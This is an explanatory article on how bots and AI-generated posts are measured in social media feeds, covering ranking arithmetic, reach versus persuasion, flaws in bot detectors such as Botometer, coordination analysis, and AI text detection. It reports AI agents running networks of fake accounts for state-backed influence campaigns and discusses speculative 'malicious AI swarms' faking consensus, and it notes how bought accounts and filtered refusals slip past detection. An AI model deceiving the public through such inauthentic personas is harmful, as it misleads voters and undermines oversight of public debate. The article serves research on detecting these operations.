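# Bots and AI-generated posts in social media feeds: measuring their effect on misinformation, reach and belief

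## What has to be measured, from posting to belief

A social bot is a social media account on which software does all or most of the posting. An AI-generated post is one whose text, image, audio or video came from a generative AI model, whoever runs the account. Many people think that bots and AI-generated posts together spread misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not the poster means to deceive) and change what the public believes. Testing this claim takes several measurements, and people often quote a result from one as if it settled the others.

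Computer scientists had studied bots before 2016, mostly as a kind of spam, but the US presidential election that year made them a political subject. In January 2017 US intelligence agencies concluded that the Russian government had tried to influence the vote, partly through the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff ran Twitter and Facebook accounts under invented American identities. Twitter later released the agency's tweets, which gave academics a large set of posts with a known hidden sponsor. "Bots" became the everyday word for the operation, although people did much of the work of running it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "human-driven botnet". A better term is "deceptive network", meaning a coordinated set of accounts that hides who runs it, whether the accounts are operated by software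 or by hand. Meta, which owns Facebook, has its own category for political cases, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Schroeder and colleagues also cite later research on the agency's Twitter operation, which found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure and that there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Ten years on, the worry has moved to AI. The day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described AI-driven disinformation as "flooding voters' feeds". A week earlier, Padmanabhan's *Voters Confront Flood of AI Misinformation Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms* (2026) had used the same image in a US outlet. The main number in the Xinhua article is a count of political advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks them, had found 220 with AI-generated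 content, worth more than $137 million, against $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The increase in spending is enormous, but it is not evidence about bots, and it doesn't show what voters saw in their feeds or whether any of them changed their minds.

Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms of AI agents, which are AI models that operate software and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The agents would keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to replies until they had faked a consensus. The researchers present these harms as conditional, and expect platform design and public scepticism to affect how large they become.

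In either form, the claim is true only if five conditions hold. Software must have published the posts, and the posts must be false or misleading. People must have seen them, including some who would not otherwise have come across the same misinformation. Some of that last group must have come to believe something new as a result.

Any of the five can fail while others hold. Bernhard (2026), in *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, an investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, found that Matryoshka, a Russian bot network posting forged news reports ahead of German state elections, reached almost nobody. Stories from Storm-1516, another Russian campaign, spread well, but the Clemson University researchers who track it told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that it usually plants them through influencers rather than bots, as marketing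 companies do.

### Automated, AI-generated, false

Much of the confusion starts with the first two links, because people use "bot", "AI" and "fake" almost interchangeably. The words name separate properties, and a post can have any one without the others.

An account that uses a fixed template to post seismograph network data on the time and magnitude of each earthquake is automated, but its posts are true and made without a generative model.

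A picture can be AI-generated without being posted by a bot or deceiving anyone. For example, The Insider's news article *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) has an illustration captioned "Cover image generated with ChatGPT". Editors chose and labelled the picture, and someone who shares the article by hand may well share the picture with it.

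The third case is misinformation that needs neither bots nor AI, and a rumour about bots is an example. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, and people claimed that the strikes had silenced Russia's propaganda accounts. They said that their replies had turned calmer. Large accounts repeated the story, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, said that it felt easier to breathe on social media. A chart from the internet company Cloudflare showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to almost nothing. But *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* (Facciani, 2026) explains that the bots in that chart were mostly web crawlers, programs that visit websites to index them for search engines. Crawlers do not post replies on X. The network-analysis company Graphika checked viral claims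 about the German party AfD, the MAGA movement and Reform UK and found no notable decline, according to its report *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

Sometimes a post is false, AI-generated and shared by a bot. The Insider reported on 16 videos from the Matryoshka network in which supposed celebrities, under a CNN logo, call Democrats criminals and urge people not to vote for them. Bloomberg described similar clips, with Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher, as AI-fabricated. Counting automated accounts does not show how many posts are false, nor does counting AI-generated images show how many accounts are bots, but memorable cases like this make it tempting to count one property and report another.

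Posts can also mislead in ways that the three properties don't cover. In the fake consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear, each post might only state an opinion, with nothing to fact-check. Readers would be misled about how many people hold that opinion.

### How a post gets into a feed

Whether anyone sees a post depends mostly on the ranking algorithm, the software that chooses and orders the posts in a user's feed. Platforms differ in the details, but X, formerly Twitter, has published a fairly full description of its "For You" feed. As of May 2026, the feed draws candidates from two pools (X, 2026). One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other holds posts from everyone else, which a model searches for those that best match the user's past behaviour. Filters then remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from accounts the user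 has blocked.

The posts that remain get a score. For each one, a neural network estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of 15 actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. (Recorded reactions of this kind go by the name of engagement.) The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

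score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

Likes and reposts have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X's description gives no values for the weights, so take some invented ones: 1 for a like, 2 for a repost, −50 for a report. A post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 0.01% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.065. A more provocative post, with chances of 8%, 2% and 0.2%, scores 0.08 + 0.04 − 0.1 = 0.02. It would collect more likes and still rank lower. The basic recipe is not new. Twitter published a formula of the same form in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

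This sum has no term for whether a post is true or whether a person wrote it. X runs separate checks for spam and for breaches of its rules, but a false post that passes them is ranked by predicted reactions like any other. A further step limits what a single account gains by posting more, because it lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears in the user's ranking. A hundred accounts with one post each would presumably escape that penalty, which is one reason to run many accounts. Another is that the accounts can like and repost one another. Schroeder and colleagues describe older deceptive networks as inflating engagement to trigger the algorithm.

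Four terms describe how posts spread. A view, or impression, is one display of a post to one user. Reach is the number of different people shown a post or set of posts. A cascade is an original post and all the reshares that descend from it. Amplification is the extra reach a post gets from a given cause, compared with its reach without that cause.

Suppose that 1,000 people each see a post ten times. The post has 10,000 views and a reach of 1,000. One of them reshares it to 500 others who had not seen it, so the cascade now has two posts and a reach of 1,500. If bots also pushed the post, and it would have reached 1,200 people without them, the bots' amplification is 300. Platforms display views, but as a rule nobody can look up amplification. View counts can also be unreliable. *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes an October 2026 Bloomberg report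 that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fictitious posts, so a view does not always mean that a person saw the post.

### The share of posts and the share of views

Because ranking affects which posts users see, a platform can fill up with AI-generated material while its users see little of it. The clearest figures come from music. Deezer, a French streaming service, runs a detector (a classifier that estimates whether an item is AI-generated) on the tracks it receives. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrived each day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up between 1 and 3% of streams.

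Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually meaning that software played the songs to collect royalties. Across the whole catalogue, the figure was 8%. If the 85% rate still held in 2026, genuine streams of AI-generated tracks would make up between 0.15 and 0.45% of all streams. Detector error is too small to explain the gap, since Deezer estimates that it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks.

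The 1 to 3% figure does not carry over to social media. Deezer keeps the AI-generated tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives that policy as the reason for the low share. The company does not mention that a day's uploads also compete for listeners with every song already in the catalogue, so new tracks of any kind would get a smaller share of streams than of uploads. This effect should be weaker in social media feeds, which favour recent posts.

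The arithmetic does carry over. If AI-generated posts are half of all posts in a feed and get 2% of the views, the average one gets about a fiftieth as many views as the average human post. If they get half of the views, the averages are equal. The share of posts alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

### From views to changed minds

The links after posting fit into one line:

people changed = people reached × share not otherwise exposed × change per person

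Suppose a network of bots shows a false claim to 1,000,000 people, 40% of whom would not otherwise have seen it, and seeing it raises a person's chance of believing it by one percentage point. Then 1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 4,000 people believe the claim because of the bots. In this invented example, the same event can be described by a figure that sounds alarming (1,000,000 people reached) or one that sounds modest (4,000 people persuaded).

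Because the terms multiply, an error in one of them changes the answer by the same factor. If the million was a count of views and the average person saw the claim five times, the reach is 200,000 and the answer is 800. If half of the views also came from bots, the answer is 400.

The line simplifies in two ways. First, it multiplies averages, which is only right if the people whom the bots newly reach respond like everybody else. This is doubtful when exposure is as concentrated as it was in the 2016 operation, where one user in a hundred accounted for most of it, particularly if those users already agreed with what they were reading. Second, it leaves out any effect on people who would have seen the claim anyway, although hearing it a second time may make it more believable.

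Belief may also be the wrong thing to measure. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told Jackson and Hendrix that Storm-1516 mostly tries to change what people talk about rather than what they think, since policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion. Such an operation could achieve its aim without changing anyone's beliefs.

Measuring two of the three factors, amplification and persuasion, means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the posts, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every estimate of either factor has to use a substitute for it.

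One stand-in for what would have happened without a campaign is the period just before it, and the Clemson team had a case unusually well suited to this comparison. They studied 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's extravagance, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery for his wife. Almost nobody had used the word "Cartier" in connection with Zelenskyy before, and it is hard to discuss the story without it. The team therefore measured the share of posts about Zelenskyy on X that contained each story's keyword, for several weeks before the story appeared and then afterwards. The share was close to zero beforehand and averaged about 8% in the week after a story's release. Because the campaign had made the stories up, it is fair to attribute nearly all of that 8% to the campaign. But posts that mock a story also contain its keyword, so the share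 measures attention and doesn't show how many people believed the story.

Comparing before with after is unreliable when other things change at the same time, or when the "before" is only an impression. The people who found their replies calmer after the Yandex strikes were making this kind of comparison.

Another stand-in is the people who did not see the post. This comparison is worse than it looks because the ranking algorithm shows a post to the users who seem most likely to react to it, and those users are often already sympathetic to it. If viewers of a false claim believe it more than non-viewers do, the post may have persuaded them, or the algorithm may have shown it to people already inclined to believe it.

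Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose a computer randomly assigns each of 20,000 volunteers, with equal probability, to see the post or not. Because the assignment doesn't depend on age, politics or gullibility, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded, and chance differences between them shrink as the groups grow. The share of non-viewers who believe the claim is then a fair estimate of the share of viewers who would have believed it without the post. If 12% of the viewers believe the claim and 11% of the non-viewers do, the estimated change is one percentage point. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points, which in the example above means that the post changed the beliefs of between 500 and 7,500 people.

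Random assignment shows cause and effect only for the step being randomised. In an experiment on belief, everyone in the first group sees the post, so the result can't show how many people would have seen it in a real feed. The International AI Safety Report 2026 could therefore consistently conclude that AI-generated content measurably changes beliefs in experiments and that there was still little evidence of it manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. Randomising the earlier steps is harder. Usually only the platform can do it, and resharing distorts the result. When someone in the first group passes the post to someone in the second, both have seen it, and the measured difference comes out too small.

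## Identifying automated accounts

It is hard to tell from outside whether software published a post. The platform can see an account's logins and devices, but researchers see only its public activity and have to infer automation from that. Most published figures about bots come from detectors that score accounts one at a time.

Researchers first collect each account's profile, recent posts, and lists of followers and followed accounts. Until 2023 Twitter let academics download such data at little or no cost, which is why most of this research is about Twitter. A program then turns the data into numbers that describe the account, called features. Some features concern timing, such as the number of posts per day and the gaps between them. Others describe the account's network (whom it reposts, how many followers its contacts have), its language (how positive the posts are, how often they contain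 nouns) or its profile (its age, whether it has a picture). None of these features measures automation directly, since an account that posts at four every morning may be run by a script or by a nurse who works night shifts.

Next, the researcher trains a classifier on thousands of accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". The classifier learns which combinations of features separate the two groups and gives any new account a score. To count bots, the researcher picks a threshold and treats every account that scores above it as a bot.

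Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University launched in 2014 as BotOrNot, let anyone apply this procedure to a Twitter account by entering its username. It uses a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that each sort accounts by a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees' results are combined into a score from 0 to 1, which the website showed on a scale from 0 to 5. According to Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Botometer uses more than 1,000 features, and by 2019 its training data held 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as humans.

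Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, ran BotOrNot on accounts tweeting about the campaign and estimated that about 400,000 bots had produced some 3.8 million tweets, roughly a fifth of the conversation. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated that 9 to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. Journalists and academics repeated both of these early estimates for years. Both come from counting accounts that a classifier labelled as bots, so their accuracy depends on the classifier's error rates.

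### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Suppose that 5% of accounts are bots and that a detector classifies 90% of bots and 90% of humans correctly. Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 45 of the 50 bots and 95 of the 950 humans. Only 32% of the 140 flagged accounts would be bots, and the rest would be people.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common bots were to begin with:

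| True share of bots | Share of accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 15% | 22% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

Headlines report the figure in the middle column. When bots are rare, this figure changes little with the actual number of bots. Five times as many bots raises it only from 10.8% to 14%, and it would be 10% even with no bots at all.

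If the error rates are known, anyone can undo the distortion, much as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the false-positive rate is the share of humans the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of bots it catches. With 14% of accounts flagged, the estimated share of bots is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%, which is correct. But if the false-positive rate is really 12%, the answer drops to 2.6%. A two-point error in the false-positive rate nearly halves the estimate, so that rate has to be known very precisely for the same kind of accounts as the ones in the study.

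### The case against Botometer

Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer often mistook real people for bots. In April 2018, with the usual threshold of half the scale, it flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter. In May 2019 it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 36% of the bots on a list compiled by *New Scientist* and 60.7% of those in Botwiki, a catalogue of openly automated accounts. If 5% of 1,000 accounts were bots, the error rate for Nobel laureates and the detection rate for the *New Scientist* list would result in 32 bots and 114 humans being flagged, so only 22% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

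In *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also found Botometer's scores so imprecise that most studies using them would unknowingly count many humans as bots and many bots as humans. They tested the tool on five sets of verified humans and verified bots. Its developers had trained it on some of those sets, which should have made it look more accurate.

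The chance that an account with a given score is a bot depends on how common bots are, so a bot-detection tool has to assume a share. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the ordinary score assumes about half of all accounts are bots. Under that assumption, an account scoring 76% has a 76% chance of being a bot. If the true share is 15%, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 36%, and if the share is 5%, to 14%. Researchers trying to measure how common bots are therefore need to know the answer before they can choose the right threshold, and changing the threshold can produce nearly any estimate.

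Keller and Klinger used Botometer, with an unusually strict threshold of 76%, to conclude that the share of bots among the Twitter followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the exercise with the same threshold in May 2019, 270,572 of 521,991 accounts (51.8%) were over it. The tool's scores had probably shifted, so the same threshold no longer separated accounts in the same way. The real share of bots surely didn't rise that much in 20 months.

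They then took every 2,500th account from the list of alleged bots, ordered by score, and examined all 109 by hand, looking at timing patterns, the software used to post, and conversations with others. They found no social bots. This shows that the figure of 51.8% was almost entirely error. It doesn't prove that German parties had no bots among their followers, because with a sample of 109, up to about 2.7% of the listed accounts, or some 7,400, could still be bots. Gallwitz and Kreil also define a social bot narrowly, as an automated account that a malicious operator passes off as human, and mention finding a few partly automated accounts that fall outside the definition.

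Botometer's developers had several answers. On their website, they advised users to compare whole distributions of scores rather than apply a cut-off, because they said few accounts are completely automated. Version 3 added a "complete automation probability", which applies Bayes' rule with an assumed bot share of 15%. This is a better assumption than 50%, but Gallwitz and Kreil trace the 15% to an earlier version of Botometer, so the calculation still depends on the tool's own output. By May 2019 the false-positive rate for Congress had fallen to 0.4%, but the critics suspect that the developers had simply added its members to the training data as examples of humans. President Biden's official account still scored 3.8 out of 5 in May 2022.

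Emilio Ferrara, one of the tool's original developers, gave the most direct defence in the survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). Ferrara cites an independent test of version 2 that found over 90% accuracy on most bot datasets, with clear differences between types of bot, and says the developers dealt with this unevenness in version 3 by choosing the training data better. But the 90% is the proportion of bots that the tool detected. The base-rate problem comes from the humans it wrongly flags, which a test on datasets of bots can't measure, so the developers' reply and the critics' objection can both be correct.

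Hays and colleagues explained in 2023 why bot detectors can do so well in tests and so badly in use. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*, they showed that very short decision trees, using only a few features, nearly match the best detectors on most standard datasets. This is probably because the datasets are easy. If someone collects the bots from one spam campaign and the humans in some other way, a classifier can score highly by learning how the two samples differ, without learning much about bots. Such classifiers do poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Gallwitz and Kreil say that the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's own training data consists of spammy or promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, whose collectors never claimed that the accounts were automated.

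Comparing scores between groups would cancel out the error only if it were constant, and the gap between Reuters and dpa staff, who all work for news agencies, suggests that it is not. Botometer could no longer score new accounts after Twitter, by then called X, ended cheap access to its data in 2023. Many of the percentages now in the news come from companies that use their own detectors, and outsiders cannot check those detectors with the tests that Botometer failed.

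### Looking for groups of accounts

Many investigators now look for accounts that behave too much alike instead of asking whether a single account looks automated. They pick a type of behaviour, such as which links an account shares, which posts it reposts or when it is active. They then compute how similar each pair of accounts is on that behaviour, connect the pairs whose similarity is improbably high, and examine the resulting clusters.

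If two accounts each chose 20 links at random from the 500 circulating on a topic, they would have 0.8 links in common on average, and having 15 in common would be almost impossible. Real users tend to share the same popular links, so a careful analyst gives more weight to obscure links or compares the pair with ordinary users interested in the same topic.

Looking for links between accounts requires no labelled examples and produces evidence that a sceptic can inspect. *Doppelganger targets US audience on X to discredit Georgian protests* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, DFRLab, links nearly forty X accounts through stock images, odd naming patterns, overlapping creation dates and bot-like activity. Schneier (2025), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*, describes how Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked more than 50 X profiles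 that were urging Iranians to revolt. The network was created in 2023, but almost all its activity began in January 2025, a shared pattern that a detector assessing each account separately would miss. Some of the activity appears to have been synchronised with Israel's military campaign that June.

The method can also catch accounts that hardly post. In the country of Georgia, the fact-checking project Myth Detector identified 445 Facebook profiles that coordinated likes on officials' posts, according to JAMnews' *Six-fingered ‘trolls’ working for Georgia’s authorities* (2026). A detector that scores language could not have identified these profiles from their likes alone.

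Coordinated accounts are not necessarily automated. Forty people in an office can produce the same pattern, and so can party volunteers whom a campaign has asked to share a link at noon. Coordination studies can also miss a bot that works alone, or a network whose operator has varied its behaviour enough. There is no standard definition of how similar accounts must be to count as coordinated. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, note that the measures differ from study to study, so methods with high precision in one case tend to work poorly in others. A coordination study can therefore show with some confidence that particular accounts belong together, but it is a poor basis for estimating what share of all accounts are fake.

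### What platforms take down

Platforms have evidence that nobody else has, including login addresses, devices and phone numbers, so their announcements of removed accounts are the closest thing to a verified list of automated accounts. In March 2026, for example, Meta announced that it had removed an Iran-linked operation of 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages, whose invented personas included an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, as PolitiFact reported.

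Takedown lists leave out whatever the platform did not look for, did not find or chose not to announce. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, analysed comments on 19 TikTok live sessions that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, held between 18 and 29 March 2026, shortly before the election. It found a coordinated campaign large enough, in its view, that it should have triggered TikTok's automated systems. Platforms also list accounts for deception, which people can do by hand, so the number of removed accounts is not a count of bots. Because removed accounts disappear, outsiders usually can't check the platform's judgement.

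In August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). It said 200 of them were posting in a way that "could manipulate" the American debate about AI and energy, but it named none of them. Darren Linvill of Clemson University could check part of the story only because Clemson keeps data from suspended X accounts. He searched for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement at all (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). X had probably suspended them after two or three posts each. This small set of posts is the only part of the announcement that anyone outside X has checked, and one hashtag need not lead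 to all 200 accounts, so others may have had more engagement.

X's figure of 200,000 accounts in a single farm is harder to assess. *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, estimates that China and Russia each had 5,000 to 11,000 inauthentic accounts active on X between 2024 and 2026. X's figure is at least 18 times the Chinese total. Both could be right if most of the 200,000 accounts were dormant or used to sell something, but X has not published enough to tell.

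### Accounts run by language models

Older bots mostly followed fixed instructions, reposting the same links or pasting the same text, so detectors could look for repetition. Bots that use a language model repeat themselves much less. The first well-documented case of such bots was discovered only because their own posts revealed that they were automated.

ChatGPT used to refuse requests with a stock sentence that began by identifying itself as an AI language model. Yang and Menczer, both from the Indiana group behind Botometer, searched Twitter for that phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and found that 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers. This is another example of the base-rate problem, since even this phrase identified a bot only about a quarter of the time. But a number of the bot-like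 accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites, one of which imitated the name of a real news outlet, fox8. By following those links, the researchers found 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet.

Individually, the accounts in the fox8 botnet looked credible. Most were over seven years old, they had 74 followers on average, and they posted selfies copied from other sites. They mixed original tweets, replies and reposts in plausible proportions. Their connections to one another looked suspicious. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation, whereas follower counts among real people are extremely uneven. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% for pairs of other accounts that had used the same phrase. Software for recognising AI-written text could not distinguish the bots from people.

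The figure of 1,140 is a minimum. The 1,140 fox8 accounts and the 7,972 accounts in the comparison group add up to the 9,112 accounts that had posted the phrase, so every fox8 account in the study had posted it at least once. Any fox8 accounts that never posted a refusal, or whose operator filtered refusals out, were not counted. A better filter would be easy to build, and a botnet with one would not have appeared in this study at all.

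In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on campaigns in which AI agents ran networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the operators built the agents from Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. The article adds that US officials thought these were among the first cases in which such agents handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Investigators traced campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private companies in Israel.

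The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, posted memes, tagged journalists and criticised the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), although some of those followers may have been bots. The same article calls the campaigns relatively crude. IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on the DeepSeek model, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. They posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, and co-founder Maor Sellek said they were not very successful at boosting engagement. Sellek denied running influence campaigns and described the project as defensive research into how people might misuse such models.

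Buying accounts defeats part of the older method. A bought account comes with a creation date and a history from its previous owner, so its profile features can look human. Two Six Technologies found something similar on a larger scale: Russian and Chinese operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns. The firm concluded that they were not widely using agents to create accounts, either because they lacked the skill or because X's defences were good enough. This seems to conflict with the *New York Times* report, though a few operators could have adopted new methods before most others.

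In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues see no clear evidence that the fully autonomous swarms some researchers fear are running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of autonomy. At the first, people use a model to write or translate posts. At the second, people direct coordinated personas with separate identities. At the third, agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate with little supervision. At the fourth, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Posting in greater volume, or posting AI-written text from many accounts on a schedule, does not raise an operation's level.

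By this standard the September campaigns belong around the second and third levels. Agents opened accounts and coordinated what they said, but press reports do not describe any agents that chose their own objectives, and in IntelEye's case a company bought the accounts and picked the model. So the two findings are compatible, because "no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms" does not mean "no AI-run accounts". Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply judgement, local knowledge and established accounts while models supply drafts and translations. A dataset of "bots" and "humans" has no correct label for an account like this, because a person chose the message, a model wrote it, and either might have posted it.

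### One in four replies in Georgia

A claim made shortly before the 2026 US midterms involves all these difficulties. Cyabra, a company that analyses online activity for signs of manipulation, examined conversations about the race for governor of Georgia. According to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), the company attributed "as many as 1 in 4 replies on X" to inauthentic accounts in certain periods, including the week of a debate. In its headline, the Atlanta station asked how often a bot is writing the comments.

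The claim is about inauthentic accounts, which might be bots, hired people, or one person with six profiles. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or from which country, so the claim does not answer the headline's question. "As many as" a quarter of replies is a peak, presumably from the busiest or most suspicious period, and the average might be 20% or 5%. Cyabra's *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* places the activity in all the midterm races it studied mainly in the candidates' reply sections. These are a small and unusually angry part of X, so the figure is not a share of everything Georgians saw.

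WSB-TV gives no error rates for Cyabra's detector, so the company's figure of 25% could be too high or too low. By the correction formula from the base-rate example, if the detector flags 10% of replies from genuine accounts and catches 90% of fake ones, the true share is 19%. If it flags 20% of genuine replies and catches 80% of fake ones, the true share is 8%. With a very cautious detector, which flags 1% of genuine replies and catches 70% of fake ones, the true share would be 35%.

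False positives distort estimates more when researchers count replies instead of accounts, because the people who reply most are the ones who look most like bots. Suppose a conversation has no fake accounts, but the detector wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. If those belong to enthusiasts who reply three times as often as everyone else, they produce 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25% of replies, all of which would be wrongly attributed to bots.

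Cyabra's past results are some evidence against that extreme. Its *Midterms 2022 Overview* put inauthentic activity at 6 to 9% in Georgia's Senate race and only 1 to 3% in the national conversation. A method that flagged 1 to 3% of activity overall cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 3% of genuine activity, at least in that material. Nobody outside the company can say whether this still holds in 2026, in a different kind of conversation and perhaps with a different method. Cyabra's figures have since risen. Its *US Elections Disinformation Tracker* put inauthentic activity at 18% of conversations about the 2024 presidential debate on X, and in 2026 the figure was about 25% for a campaign to boycott PlayStation. Fake accounts may have multiplied, but the detector may also have come to flag accounts more readily, or heated arguments may trigger it whatever they are about.

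The evidence of coordination is more specific, but it covers only "hundreds" of accounts, which posted within seconds of one another and joined the same conversations. Real people also do this during a televised debate. If a thread gets 3,600 replies in an hour and everyone acts independently, there is a 98% chance that any given reply has another within two seconds before or after it. Stronger evidence would be the same accounts appearing together in thread after thread, including quiet ones, more often than equally active genuine users do.

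Accepting the claim would require Cyabra's definition of "inauthentic", the number of accounts and replies behind the percentage, and the figure for ordinary weeks as well as the peak. It would also require people with no stake in the result to examine random samples of the flagged and unflagged accounts, since this sort of check discredited the German study. The method would need testing on Georgians who are known to be real and post a lot, such as party volunteers and local political reporters, and on comparably heated threads that nobody has a motive to manipulate. Gallwitz and Kreil received the list of alleged bots for only one peer-reviewed Botometer study, so a company may not readily share its data.

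These reports matter because candidates act on them. In the 2026 race for governor of California, Tom Steyer's campaign used a Cyabra analysis against a rival, Xavier Becerra, in *New report uncovers coordinated smear campaign involving more than 3,100 fake accounts*. It named Becerra's own campaign as one possible operator of the network. In Georgia, the accounts attacked both candidates. WSB-TV's report makes it reasonable to believe that some fake accounts were replying to posts about the Georgia race and that some of them were working together, but the one-in-four figure is a company's unaudited maximum.

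## Identifying AI-generated posts

Researchers who cannot see who runs an account can still examine what it posts. A text detector, usually a neural network, is trained much like a bot detector, but on passages written by people and by language models. It learns which word choices and sentence patterns are more common in each. Readers can spot some of these patterns too. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in text that a model has edited as in human writing, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. One such word is weak evidence, but a detector can combine many weak clues.

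Many people use language models to improve their own drafts, so their posts don't fit neatly into "human" or "AI". In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score how heavily AI edited a text, from 0 to 1. They first compared AI-edited texts with the human originals, using similarity measures they had checked against the judgement of human annotators. The model then learned to predict the amount of editing from the edited version alone, since an analyst who finds a post online does not have the author's draft.

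The stylometric study classifies a text as human if its EditLens score is below 0.16, AI-generated if it is above 0.63, and AI-edited (other researchers say AI-assisted) if it falls in between. Posts with the same score in this middle range can differ greatly in how they were edited. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the overall amount of AI editing as its scope (how much of the text the model touched) multiplied by its intensity (how much it changed there). Completely rewriting a fifth of a post gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and lightly polishing every sentence could give 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The model may have supplied a false claim in the first post, but a false claim in the second is probably the author's own.

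In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran EditLens on 995,629 LinkedIn posts and treated the score as a continuous measure, so they didn't need to choose a cut-off. Among authors who gave the US as their country and had at least two posts in the data, the mean score was 0.49. That average could mean that nearly everyone edits moderately with AI, or that half of the authors generate whole posts and the other half use no AI.

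Pangram, a commercial detector from the company that helped develop EditLens, gives each text a label ("AI", "Human" or "Mixed") and a score from 0 to 1. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) applied it to about 30,000 texts from the websites, emails and X posts of campaigns for US political office between 2023 and 2025. Pangram flagged 7.6% of them as "AI" or "Mixed", so the share written entirely by a model is lower.

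### Why short posts drop out

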